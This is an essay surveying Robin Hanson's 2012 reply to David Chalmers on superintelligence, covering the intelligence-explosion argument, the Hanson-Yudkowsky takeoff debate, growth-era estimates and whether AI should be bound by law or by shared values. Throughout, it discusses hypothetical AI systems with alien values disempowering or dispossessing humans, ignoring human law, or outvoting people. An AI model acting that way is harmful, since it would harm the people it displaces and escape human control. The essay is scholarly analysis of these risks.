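# Superintelligence as a Conflict Between Generations: Robin Hanson's 2012 Argument and the Debate Since

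## What Chalmers argued in 2010 and why the journal invited replies

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. Much of the worry about it concerns values, meaning whatever a being wants or aims at, because a machine that outclasses us in everything might want a world that has no place for us. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that this is a familiar problem in a new setting, since human generations have long had to deal with descendants who became more powerful than their elders and stopped sharing their loyalties. He was answering an article by the philosopher David Chalmers, who replied the same year that the comparison fails because the gap in power between people and such machines would be far wider than any gap between old and young. Hanson's article was seven pages long, and Chalmers answered it in a paragraph. Others have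 since argued over the questions it raised: how far human values would change without AI, whether one generation may settle the values of the next, whether AI systems should have legal rights, and whether it would be so bad if they replaced us.

Chalmers (2010), an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, took up in *The Singularity* an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than us at every such task would be better at designing machines. It could then build one better than itself, which could build a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The word "singularity", which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983, has picked up several meanings since, and Chalmers uses it only for Good's explosion.

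### The argument for superintelligence

By AI alone Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his other name for superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person stands above a mouse. With these terms the argument takes three steps:

1. AI will exist before long.
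2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.

So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument carries the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to make further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision by humans or machines not to continue. He thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle. He defined the term narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if any obstacle counted as a defeater.

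Chalmers's time phrases are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers the steps combined, so it also means within centuries, with an extra century or so allowed. Enthusiasts had predicted much earlier dates. Good expected his machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in 2005, expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He thought the bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

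Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. The brain is a machine, so people should in time be able to emulate it, reproducing its internal workings closely enough to get roughly the same behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so beings with foresight ought to be able to produce it faster. *The Singularity: A Reply*, published two years later, relies mainly on emulation. The step to AI+ depends on an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not give us geniuses. Copying brains may not be either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible.

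The last step is Good's. If each system in a chain can design a successor that beats it by at least some fixed amount, the chain eventually reaches AI++. This supposition rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis might be false. A gain of 10 per cent might allow only 5 per cent in the next round and 2.5 per cent in the round after that, and the explosion would fizzle. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made much the same objection in 2012. Chalmers answered that his definitions already fix a minimum gain per round, which is true but leaves open whether such gains would continue. He conceded that he had no knockdown argument on that point, and was a little disappointed that none of his critics had examined the thesis itself.

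Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. It applies to any ability, perhaps programming, where having more of it brings proportionately more skill at building systems that have it. Absent defeaters, that ability explodes, and so does any other ability that rises with it. Which abilities would rise with it is an open question, though he finds it easier to believe of the ability to do science than of the ability to be happy.

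The disagreement with Hanson has little to do with this. In *Introduction*, his guest editor's preface to the replies, Awret (2012) reports that Hanson accepts the three premises, and a machine with alien values is a worry however it became so capable. The size of the gap between human and machine ability does matter, because Chalmers's answer to Hanson depends on it. If the gap is large enough, people could no more bargain with the machines than a mouse can bargain with a person.

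### What the machines would want

Chalmers distinguishes two senses in which a future could be good. It could be good for oneself and the people one cares about, or it could be good, from a neutral standpoint, that such a world exists. The two judgments may differ over the wholesale replacement of humans by machines. He calls that plausibly bad for us but allows "a case that it would be objectively good", at least for someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He does not try to settle the question.

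Chalmers adopts the working assumption that AI systems have goals, desires and preferences, all of which he calls values. He admits that this may be anthropomorphic. In a world with AI++, what happens may depend largely on what the AI++ values. The natural approach is to shape the values of the early systems and hope that those systems pass them on.

How hard that is depends on how the machines are made. A human-based AI is an enhanced human being or an emulation of one. It would start with more or less the same basic values as the original person, including the faults, which Chalmers considers an advantage because we understand those faults well. Its values would still diverge a little from the original's because its circumstances would differ. For example, an emulation that shares its original's wish to survive may come to care more about emulations than other people do. A non-human-based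 AI, which its makers program, train or evolve from scratch, would not inherit a person's values in this way. Chalmers would prefer human-based AI to come first, but he thought it entirely possible that other research would produce AI sooner.

Chalmers suggests that we try to give machines of non-human origin a concern for human survival and well-being, a readiness to obey human commands, and a liking for much of what we like, such as scientific progress, peace and justice. Even then, a machine that wants our wishes fulfilled might change our wishes, and one that wants the same things as we do may end up competing with us for them. When a system learns or evolves, designers cannot simply write in its values and can only reward or select for certain kinds of behaviour. He also thinks that a system that evolved by out-reproducing its rivals is not especially likely to defer to another species.

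Chalmers then writes that if a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values exists at any point, we can expect "disaster (relative to our values)". The machine need not be malicious. If it values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, he does not expect humans to survive in the long run. If it values human existence only as one instance of conscious or intelligent life, he considers our chances "at best unclear". Hanson quoted this passage against him in 2010 and again in 2012.

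Chalmers gives this strong claim little support where he makes it. Indifference alone would not kill us, so the argument needs another step, which is presumably competition. Elsewhere in the article he notes that machines with bodies might need the same space and energy as we do. A being that outclasses us and does not care about us has no obvious reason to leave us a share. Hanson (2010) had already complained in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a blog post written some months before the journal received the article, that Chalmers never says exactly why different values should end so badly.

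Giving the first machines good values would not guarantee that the machines they build will share them. In a crisis, the first machines might have to build a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get its values right. An upgrade might also have unforeseen effects. David Hume held that a being of any intelligence can have any values, but Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject its makers' values as irrational. Later machines would then be harder to steer, though they might also be better than us. Chalmers leans towards Hume, without much confidence.

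Some writers, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, hope to remove the risk with provably friendly AI, meaning systems that we can prove will always have certain benign values, as will every system descended from them. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first AI or AI++ to come about this way. He still called it "a sort of ideal that we might aim for", a phrase Hanson would hold him to. More modestly, he advised that we do our best with the first generation of AI+, then leave it to those machines to work out how to perpetuate the values. He also suggested that we might give early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people have time to study one generation before allowing the next.

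Chalmers knew that Hanson disagreed. Footnote 19, attached to the sentence about disaster, cites a 2009 blog post in which Hanson held that it matters more for AI systems to be law-abiding than to share our values. Chalmers replies with what he calls "an obvious worry". An AI system that is both much more powerful than we are and different enough from us in its values "will have little incentive to obey our laws". He grants that such systems may well have laws of their own, but these "may not protect us any better than our laws protect ants". Ants live among us, but our laws do them little good because they cannot own anything or enforce a contract.

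### Four places for humans

If the machines do arrive, Chalmers sees four possible places for us in their world: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He dismisses extinction in a line. Isolation would mean living with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps with one side or the other inside a virtual world. He likens it to a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. Inferiority would mean sharing a world with the machines as lesser beings. He doubts that this could work, since they would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, and he fears that it would make our lives much less significant. It might be more attractive if the machines valued our happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

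That leaves integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. To keep pace we would probably have to give up our biology, either by replacing the brain part by part or by scanning it, running the result on a computer and then improving on it. Much of the article is about whether the person would survive such a change, and Chalmers concludes that the gradual way is the safest. His preference for integration is demanding, since a long and comfortable life among superior beings would not satisfy it.

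### The journal's symposium

Chalmers wanted more academics to take up the subject. He thought it was a shame that they had largely ignored Good's article, even though Good was an eminent academic himself, and that the discussion had gone on in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of the independent Singularity Institute. Awret recalls talking it over with him at the closing party of the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. They agreed that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, in which philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others would comment and Chalmers would reply. The journal printed its call for responses directly after Chalmers's article and received enough to fill two issues.

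In his reply Chalmers counted 26 contributions. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers and people from other fields, such as physics and psychiatry; Hanson was the only economist. Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to the singularity. About four endorsed it wholeheartedly, about eleven leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. He considered the articles by Hanson and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz mildly sceptical, because they played down the idea without quite denying that it would happen. These groups total 25 because Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness, appears in none of them. "Mildly sceptical" describes Hanson only loosely. Like Chalmers, he expected machines of enormous mental capacity within centuries, but he doubted that they posed any new kind of problem.

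Chalmers also named Hanson as one of three contributors who wrote mainly about how to handle a singularity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would hold off anything stronger until people understood the risks. Roman Yampolskiy, another AI researcher, studied how to confine an AI so that it cannot escape. Hanson proposed contracts between the generations. Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists his piece, "Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict", at pages 119 to 125 of the first issue. Awret (2016) later collected the two issues in a book, *The Singularity*.

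## Hanson's route to the argument, 1994 to 2010

Hanson had been writing about machine minds for sixteen years when he first answered Chalmers, and he compared them with human generations from early on. He trained as a physicist and spent nine years in AI research before he became an economist. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if designing intelligence proved so hard that people learned to copy brains first. "Upload" was his word for an emulation. He compared making one to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works.

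### Copies, wages and children

Hanson treated the arrival of uploads as an economic event. It would begin when investors started paying for uploads because uploads can work, and it would speed up because they are easy to copy. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to lend a copy of her the price of its own brain and body. If she expects the copy to repay the loan and still find its life worth living, she has no reason to refuse. The same is true of each later offer, so lawyers' wages fall to the lowest that any such upload will accept. A few willing lawyers are enough to cause this, provided they can't conspire to keep wages up. Many other lawyers lose their work, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of one woman.

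Copying also changes which values are common. Hanson thought that evolution acts on ordinary human values too slowly to keep up with a changing economy, although a group like the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century, might come to dominate if conditions stayed stable long enough. Uploads remove the delay, because a copy needs no upbringing and starts with the values of its original. The uploads who spent their money most effectively on making more copies would soon outnumber the rest. Hanson expected them to value life even when it was short and hard. They would seldom raise children, since copying an adult is cheaper, and they might mind the loss of a recent copy about as much as a drinker minds forgetting a party. Competition alone would make our successors' values very different from ours, even if nobody designed a mind badly.

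He still believed that almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. People who owned shares in firms that lent to uploads could stop working and grow richer. He advised readers to spread their savings accordingly. He advised governments to tax uploads if they must, but not to ban them, and admitted that politicians often miss such bargains.

Hanson answered the worry that uploads might take everything by force with a question: "What if our children take over, refusing to pay back their student loans", or refusing to pay for Social Security? He also asked why short people do not rise up one night and kill the tall, and answered that short people have tall friends, and that after such a massacre nobody would know which group came next. He argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads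 live among us and trade and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else. In a footnote he extended this argument to any AI system capable of wanting to revolt.

Much of the 2012 argument is already in this article, as is a difficulty that Hanson did not address. Short and tall people think at the same speed, but he calculated that a human-shaped upload seven millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as we do. An hour's conversation with one of us would last almost eleven days for the upload. Some uploads might choose to run at our speed, but it is hard to see how the fast ones would come to see us as friends.

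### One machine or the whole economy

Hanson next modelled how machine intelligence would affect economic growth. In the simple model of *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), machines can replace human labour as well as assist it, growth rates could easily rise tenfold, and wages could fall as fast as computer prices do. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three eras: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and he asked whether a fourth might follow. For most of that span, he had to rely on output figures that others had inferred from rough guesses about population. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may instead have accelerated continuously, without separate eras.

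Hanson's account of how a new era begins is the part that matters for the argument about values. Some process is always growing faster than the economy around it, but almost all such processes slow down as the size of the economy limits them. Only a handful have changed the economy so deeply that the rest of it sped up to match. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained why machine minds could be the next. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheap substitutes for human workers would affect almost everything, whereas a huge improvement in a small sector would not. The machines he had in mind need not be smarter than people, and they would speed up growth because they could be made quickly and in large numbers.

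Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who hoped for provably friendly AI, expected a fast local takeoff, nicknamed "foom", in which one system improves itself so quickly that it outgrows the rest of the world combined. He and Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces the exchange in full. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson gave the starkest version of the claim he was resisting, that an unnoticed machine in a basement might become able to take over the world in a weekend.

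Yudkowsky started from evolution. Natural selection has produced cats and human brains while the process of selection has hardly changed. People have likewise built up science with brains that science has barely altered. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving its own ability to make improvements, so each gain would help it find the next. An ordinary processor core can perform about a million billion sequential operations in a week, he said, though a few weeks sounds absurdly short to us.

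Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build still better ones. His team pursued this plan for years and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could outpace everyone else by improving its own tools, it should have been this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. This one failure doesn't show that a machine would fail too, because Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not its brains, which is the difference Yudkowsky cared about.

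By December 2008 Hanson had decided that the "real sticking point" was locality, meaning whether the growth happens inside one system or across many. He distinguished a system's architecture, the few design choices that shape all of it, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add. He argued that if AI systems improve mainly by gaining content, developers will share and copy it, and the whole industry may grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. In his view, a runaway would need a long series of deep discoveries about architecture. Twenty discoveries that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its power by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky saw the human brain as evidence for such architectural jumps. It has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together cannot match one person's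 abilities.

Whether a single system or the whole economy does the growing matters for values. A single system that outgrew everything else would impose its own values, and the only protection would be whatever its makers had put into it. If the whole economy does the growing, there will be many machines, and they will need ways to keep the peace with one another. Hanson relied on this need when he predicted that emulations would leave humans alone mainly because exterminating us would "threaten the institutions ems use to keep peace with each other".

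Yudkowsky did not accept this even for a world of many machines. He argued that they would only have to get ahead of us, not of one another, and would then all profit by writing the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system. Hanson replied that machines would find it hard to agree on that while preserving the institutions they relied on. Yudkowsky thought that minds able to read each other's source code would manage it easily. Both were reasoning from general principles, Hanson from economists' models of selfish agents and Yudkowsky from what software could do. There is some historical support for Yudkowsky's view, since states have often dispossessed one group while still enforcing contracts among everyone else.

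He also asked Hanson what would be good about a future in which almost nobody shared our values, and soon afterwards expanded on this worry in his essay "Value is Fragile". Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

### A country to retire to

In October 2009 Hanson published "Prefer Law to Values", the blog post that Chalmers later cited in his footnote about ants. Hanson had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like to have. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, easy to kill and lower in status than people. When he asked how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose every human privilege. Within a few days of this, before or after, he attended a workshop of about two dozen experts, who were happy to accept impressive robots but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots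 to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point, and he used a comparison to explain why.

Suppose you had to leave your country for good. Besides people you knew and liked, you would want a place that rewarded your skills, sold you good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. You would not look for a country whose people were short and sickly, or choose one by its citizens' answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about people's beliefs. The same considerations apply to the immigrants you admit. You would want capable people who obey the law, and would otherwise have little reason to care what they valued.

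Hanson allowed some exceptions. Immigrants who enjoy your favourite hiking trails will crowd them, though those who share your taste in food will bring more of it to the shops. In a democracy, newcomers might vote to overturn the laws under which you prosper, and very unhappy ones might revolt. He thought peace and productivity would usually matter more. He said much the same about children, whom we take care to raise to obey the law, and about wild animals, which follow no laws and which, he claimed, we don't really like.

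He then divided the future into two eras. In the first, robots are not vastly more capable than people. He argued that we should want them to be as capable as possible, because they will be our partners, and that we should want a law both sides accept as a good enough way to settle disputes. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, we need not care much what they want.

In the second era the robots far exceed us and our skills are worth little to them. We are then like a pensioner choosing a country to retire to, who doesn't need the locals to value his skills but does need them to respect his property. Hanson's condition for a good retirement was that the robots use the same law with us as among themselves. If they do, he thought, our savings should buy us a comfortable place on the edge of their world, from which to "watch it all in wonder".

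The first era is more believable because each side loses something if the other stops cooperating. In the second, the robots gain nothing from us except the use of property they rent from us, so the case for it depends on the condition about a single law. The only support for that condition is the argument about institutions that Yudkowsky had rejected the year before. The comparison with pensioners also makes our position look better than it is. A pensioner can choose among countries and leave if he has chosen badly. The people who make the laws where he lives also presumably expect to be old one day, whereas robots will never become human.

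One reader objected that if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we can also give them other values, such as non-violence. That is a good reply to someone designing a robot, but most people will live among robots that somebody else designed. Another blogger, who largely agreed with Hanson, made this the main reason for preferring law, since outsiders can check whether a powerful agent follows a simple rule far more easily than they can check what it values. We already regulate companies this way, with rules on things like toilet breaks, because nobody can tell whether a company has the values it advertises.

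Another reader asked about a robot that wants to turn everything into paperclips, a stock example of a machine whose goal is harmless in itself but has no natural limit. Hanson's claim was conditional, so a paperclip maker that could only trade would be no worse than a rich customer who buys up all the steel. But such a machine would prefer to take the steel as soon as taking was cheaper than buying, and its goal gives it no reason to hold back. The same reader thought that Hanson's market could work if many robots kept each other in check, but that the law would then have to stop any of them from centralising power, a rule that Hanson's post does not include.

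### Three reasons to fear a robot

Six months later Hanson read Chalmers's article and replied on his blog. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he accused Chalmers of an "unhealthy obsession with foreigner values", which he called common among people who know no economics. Since Chalmers had not said why machines with the wrong values would bring disaster, Hanson listed the reasons people have for fearing foreigners and asked which had to do with values.

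The first is fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and behaved as they did, so it was probably safest to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. Hanson thought this explains our fear of robots but does not justify it. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which require only that the parties can translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect.

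The second is the fear of being outbid by the rich. A century ago, people with a strong hereditary love of working with horses could foresee that cars would lower their wages. Most of the horses fared worse, because their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. For many purposes only your absolute income matters. But some things, such as houses with a sea view, are in fixed supply, and other people's wealthy descendants may price yours out. Hanson answered the worry that your descendants might not survive at all by arguing that interest rates had long been high, so modest savings would support many descendants as long as property rights were secure.

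Hanson granted that the remaining fear, of war and theft, was real. But he argued that large groups have learned to restrain each other by making commitments and monitoring the acts that matter, with little help from sympathy. He added that the mere possibility of a future theft does not justify exterminating the possible thieves today. He concluded that differing values matter mainly for the first fear, which he thought had little relevance in the modern world.

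I would expect most economists to recognise this as a fair account of how countries get along now.

A commitment holds, though, when breaking it has consequences. If one side becomes too strong to punish, whether it keeps its word depends on what it wants, so the third fear is about values after all.

Hanson added that being outbid can get worse as others become more like you. If you want a sea view and they prefer mountains, their wealth hardly affects what you get. To illustrate his point, suppose that you own one unit of wealth, your neighbours own 99 between them, and everyone spends a tenth of their wealth on a fixed stretch of coast. You get 1/100 of the coast. If your neighbours become ten times richer, your share falls to 1/991. If they want only mountains, you get the whole coast however rich they are.

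The example works because a sea view is useful only to someone who likes the sea. Land, energy and metal are useful for almost any purpose, so a machine with very strange tastes may still want the land we live on. The paperclip maker shares none of our tastes, but it competes with us for all three.

"Shared values" can also mean two different things. Two people who each want a sea view for themselves share a value and are rivals, but if both want the same one of them to have the view, they are allies. Chalmers had noticed the rivalry, but he meant the second kind of sharing when he hoped that machines would value human survival, and Hanson's example does not apply to it. The blogger who had sided with Hanson over law conceded this, saying that trading with the world economy could not compare with having that economy wish above all to please you.

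Hanson also reused his argument from the 2008 debate. Chalmers had described a capacity that amplifies itself as each system builds a better system. Hanson objected that the ability to make anything depends on the price of inputs, and therefore on the whole world economy, which no single system contains.

The comments persuaded him that readers had missed his main point, and on 6 April he added a clarification. He was not saying that we have nothing to fear from robots, or that their values make no difference. He was saying that worrying about how far their values differ from ours distracts us from better precautions, and he named two that would suit robots, aliens or different human peoples:

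1. Make the line between them and us matter less than other lines, by living intermingled, so that many natural alliances include members of both groups.
2. Use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the groups, and minimise any formal difference in how those institutions treat them and us.

The first repeats his 1994 advice about uploads, and the difference in speed is as much of an obstacle to it as before. The second is meant to ensure that robots could not attack us without also attacking their own law.

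One reader of the 2010 post raised a problem that Hanson never quite dealt with. The reader wrote that people with different values produce political outcomes the rest of us dislike, and asked Hanson to imagine socially conservative robots who opposed free markets. Hanson had already conceded in 2009 that we should prefer robots who vote as most voters do, if they can vote at all, but he treated this as a minor exception. Institutions that treat robots and people alike would presumably give robots the vote, and in Hanson's 1994 article machine minds multiply as fast as factories can build them. He had remarked there that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification. Without that change, the machines would soon be the majority and could legally change the law that protects us.

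## The 2012 paper: ordinary growth and ordinary conflict between generations

Hanson's blog posts of 2009 and 2010 were about what people should want from robots, but his 2012 journal article, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, is mostly a complaint that Chalmers had added little to what economists already knew. Chalmers had kept speculative detail out of his account of superintelligence, and Hanson thought the resulting description was so weak that ordinary history would eventually satisfy it. He granted that a weak description can bring an issue to a wider audience, but wrote that once one knows how fast the world has grown and what generations quarrel about, it is "hard to see much value in Chalmers' added analysis".

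Half of the article is about growth and half is about conflict. The growth half comes to five steps:

1. Over its history humanity has become far more capable at almost every task, mental tasks included.
2. The rate of growth has also jumped, once with farming and again with industry, and in recent centuries machines have improved faster than people.
3. If these trends continue, our civilisation will have vastly greater mental capacity within a few centuries, and so, probably, will many individual machines or creatures in it.
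4. A civilisation like that satisfies Chalmers's definition of superintelligence.
5. So we should expect superintelligence simply because known trends continue, and we don't need Chalmers's special argument about machines that design better machines.

Much of the argument depends on step 4. Hanson calls a person, team, city or nation "intelligent" if it has relatively high ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Humanity has clearly become more intelligent in this sense. He adds that individuals score higher too, even on tests that exclude outside help. In rich countries, average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade for roughly a century, a trend called the Flynn effect.

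### How fast the next era would grow

Hanson compares eras by their doubling times, the time a population or an economy takes to double. The last column gives the number of doublings in each period, which is the period's length divided by its doubling time.

| Era | Doubling time | Period | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 100,000 years | about a million years, from 10,000 people to 10 million | 10 |
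| Farming | about 1,000 years | from 5,000 to 300 years ago | nearly 5 |
| Industry | about 15 years | the last century | nearly 7 |

Growth sped up about a hundredfold from foraging to farming and about 67-fold from farming to industry. If it sped up by a similar factor again, the economy's doubling time would fall from fifteen years to between 1.8 and 2.7 months. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow more than twentyfold in a year.

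Hanson had given other figures before. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. Two years later, Hanson's preferred model gave 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier jump the next one resembled. In 2008, in a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold and the economy to double in a week to a month. The figures vary partly because his assumptions about foragers differ. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum has them doubling about every 250,000 years, not every 100,000. The figures also vary because the 2000 model treats fifteen years as the pace of an economy halfway through a long transition and puts the underlying doubling time of industry at 6.3 years. A jump as large as the earlier ones would be enormous under any of these assumptions, but the predicted number of weeks or months depends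 on which are used.

The date of the next era is harder to estimate than its speed. Hanson reasoned that industry has already been through more doublings than foraging or farming, so a new era, if one is coming, should start within a century or so. His round figures for 2012 do not support this, since they give foraging ten doublings and the last century of industry fewer than seven. His 2000 paper does support it, with 8.9 doublings for hunting, 7.6 for farming and more than 9.2 for industry. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post on the doublings of world output since the year 0, lists only six complete doublings between 1765 and 1995.

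If industry had lasted only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, Hanson's preferred model would have put the next era in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth while each era dominated, he got 2067 or 2075. He also tested his models using only data up to 1900. A simpler model, which he liked less, predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it had industry arriving four decades too late. He concluded that such models predict growth rates better than they predict dates.

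The data behind all this are poor. One modeler of long-run growth, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, thought them so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than loose verbal debate. Recent decades also fit the pattern badly. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the fastest doubling as taking fifteen years and ending in 1975. The next took twenty years, and the one after that has taken longer. *Historical economic growth trends*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, leaves open whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown deserves more weight.

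The survey also mentions a limit that matters for Hanson's fifth step. An economy of people can't double much faster than every ten or twenty years unless they radically change how many children they have. Machines that substitute for human workers would remove that limit, and Hanson himself suggested that they might start the next era. So the extrapolation does rely on assumptions about AI, since a doubling every few months seems to require machines that can do most of what people do. That is close to Chalmers's first premise, but Hanson doesn't need the rest of Chalmers's argument. He needs a great many machines about as able as we are, even if they aren't good at designing their own successors.

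### Chalmers's answer on timing

Hanson found Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant. Chalmers replied that Hanson ignored "the crucial temporal element". Given enough time, he said, the Flynn effect might lead to AI++, but three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which he thought would get us to AI+ at best. That seems about right. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a 90-point gain is six standard deviations, so an average person three centuries from now would score about as high as one person in a billion does today. Such people would be remarkable, but not as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse.

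Hanson had said only that the Flynn effect could be enough if growth sped up again. Chalmers recognized this condition, and his main objection was that Hanson "gives no argument for this enormous speed-up". He granted that economic and cultural growth might be more powerful than the Flynn effect. But by Hanson's own account, it took 100,000 years to produce one step as large as that from mouse to human, and Chalmers asked why the next should take only centuries.

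In *When Is “Soon”?*, his reply to Chalmers, Hanson supposed that as much change might happen in the next 300 years as in the last 100,000. His own figures support this, though he did not spell out how. The last 100,000 years include about one doubling by foragers, nearly five by farmers, and nearly seven in the last century. Hanson gives no figure for the two centuries before that, when industry was getting started, but the list in *Hyperbolic growth* suggests two or three, which brings the total to about fifteen. If a doubling now takes fifteen years, the next 300 years will include twenty, and even if it takes twenty years, they will include fifteen. On this measure, Hanson's supposition requires no new era, because the speed-up Chalmers asked him to justify had already happened.

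Twenty doublings multiply the economy about a millionfold, which falls short of a rough test for superintelligence that Chalmers provides in his answer to McDermott. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and he places it as far above us as we are above a dog, if not a mouse. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so if we take "hundreds" to be 300, the being does the work of nearly 50 billion geniuses. Reaching that number takes about 35 doublings, which would take more than 500 years at fifteen years each, or about nine years at three months each.

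If the present growth trend continued, it would still be well short of Chalmers's own benchmark after three centuries, while a new era of growth would reach it within a decade of starting. Hanson's conclusion therefore does depend on a new era. His evidence for one is that growth has jumped before. This is an argument, contrary to what Chalmers said, but not a strong one, because there have been so few jumps.

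### Whether a doubling of the economy is a gain in intelligence

This counting assumes that output measures mental capacity. In 2000 Hanson used world product as a stand-in for human abilities in general, because it measures how well population, technology and capital let people get what they value. But for most of history new abilities mainly went into feeding more people at about the same standard of living, so the forager doublings in the table are doublings of population. Ten million foragers can do more than ten thousand, but that doesn't mean any of them became a thousand times cleverer.

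Chalmers hoped that an intelligence explosion would cure all known diseases, end poverty and bring extraordinary scientific advances. Hanson argues that these results depend on the total capacity of a civilisation, not on what an isolated person can do. The idea that a society can think better or worse has good support. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that cultural evolution can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" through political, legal and scientific institutions, which process information and help people decide.

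Chalmers stipulated in 2010 that a person whose thinking relies on technology outside the skull counts as an artificial system, and that the human baseline stays at present standards, so he can't object that a civilisation of people with good tools isn't artificial. He does exclude some of what Hanson counts, because he treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He also warned that for any measure on which intelligence explodes there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. The conclusion is therefore meaningful only if the measure agrees with our ordinary sense of intelligence, and world product does not agree with it very well. Hanson says that for many mental tasks we are already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. That is believable for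 arithmetic and record-keeping, but much harder to believe for holding a conversation or working out whether somebody is lying.

An advantage in inherited knowledge also differs from an advantage in mental capacity. A baby born 100,000 years ago and raised in a modern city would presumably learn to read and hold down a job, but a mouse raised there could not. Almost all of our advantage over the people of that time lies in things they could have learned, whereas Chalmers's comparison is about a difference in capacity. Hanson's doublings are good evidence that the world will change enormously, but weaker evidence about how the minds in it will compare with ours, which is what affects whether the two sides can deal with each other.

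### Descendants and their quarrels

The half of the article about conflict does not need superintelligence to arrive in any particular way. Its steps are these:

1. Future superintelligences will come from us and resemble us in some ways, so they will be our descendants.
2. Unless everyone and everything in the future is equally capable, less capable older generations will exist alongside more capable newer ones.
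3. Generations that overlap compete for resources, and older generations have wishes about how younger ones behave.
4. Chalmers's fears about superintelligence are all fears of one or the other.
5. So Chalmers has given no reason to think that superintelligence would bring a new kind of conflict.

Hanson used "descendants" loosely to mean anything that we give rise to and that echoes us in its form and details. He was sure that much of their design and content would come from us, but he did not claim to know what mix of biology and machinery they would be made of. A descendant in this sense need not share our genes, grow up among us or care what happens to us. Even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips qualifies if human engineers designed it. Human children far exceed these criteria, so calling both children and machines descendants tells us little about how much else they have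 in common.

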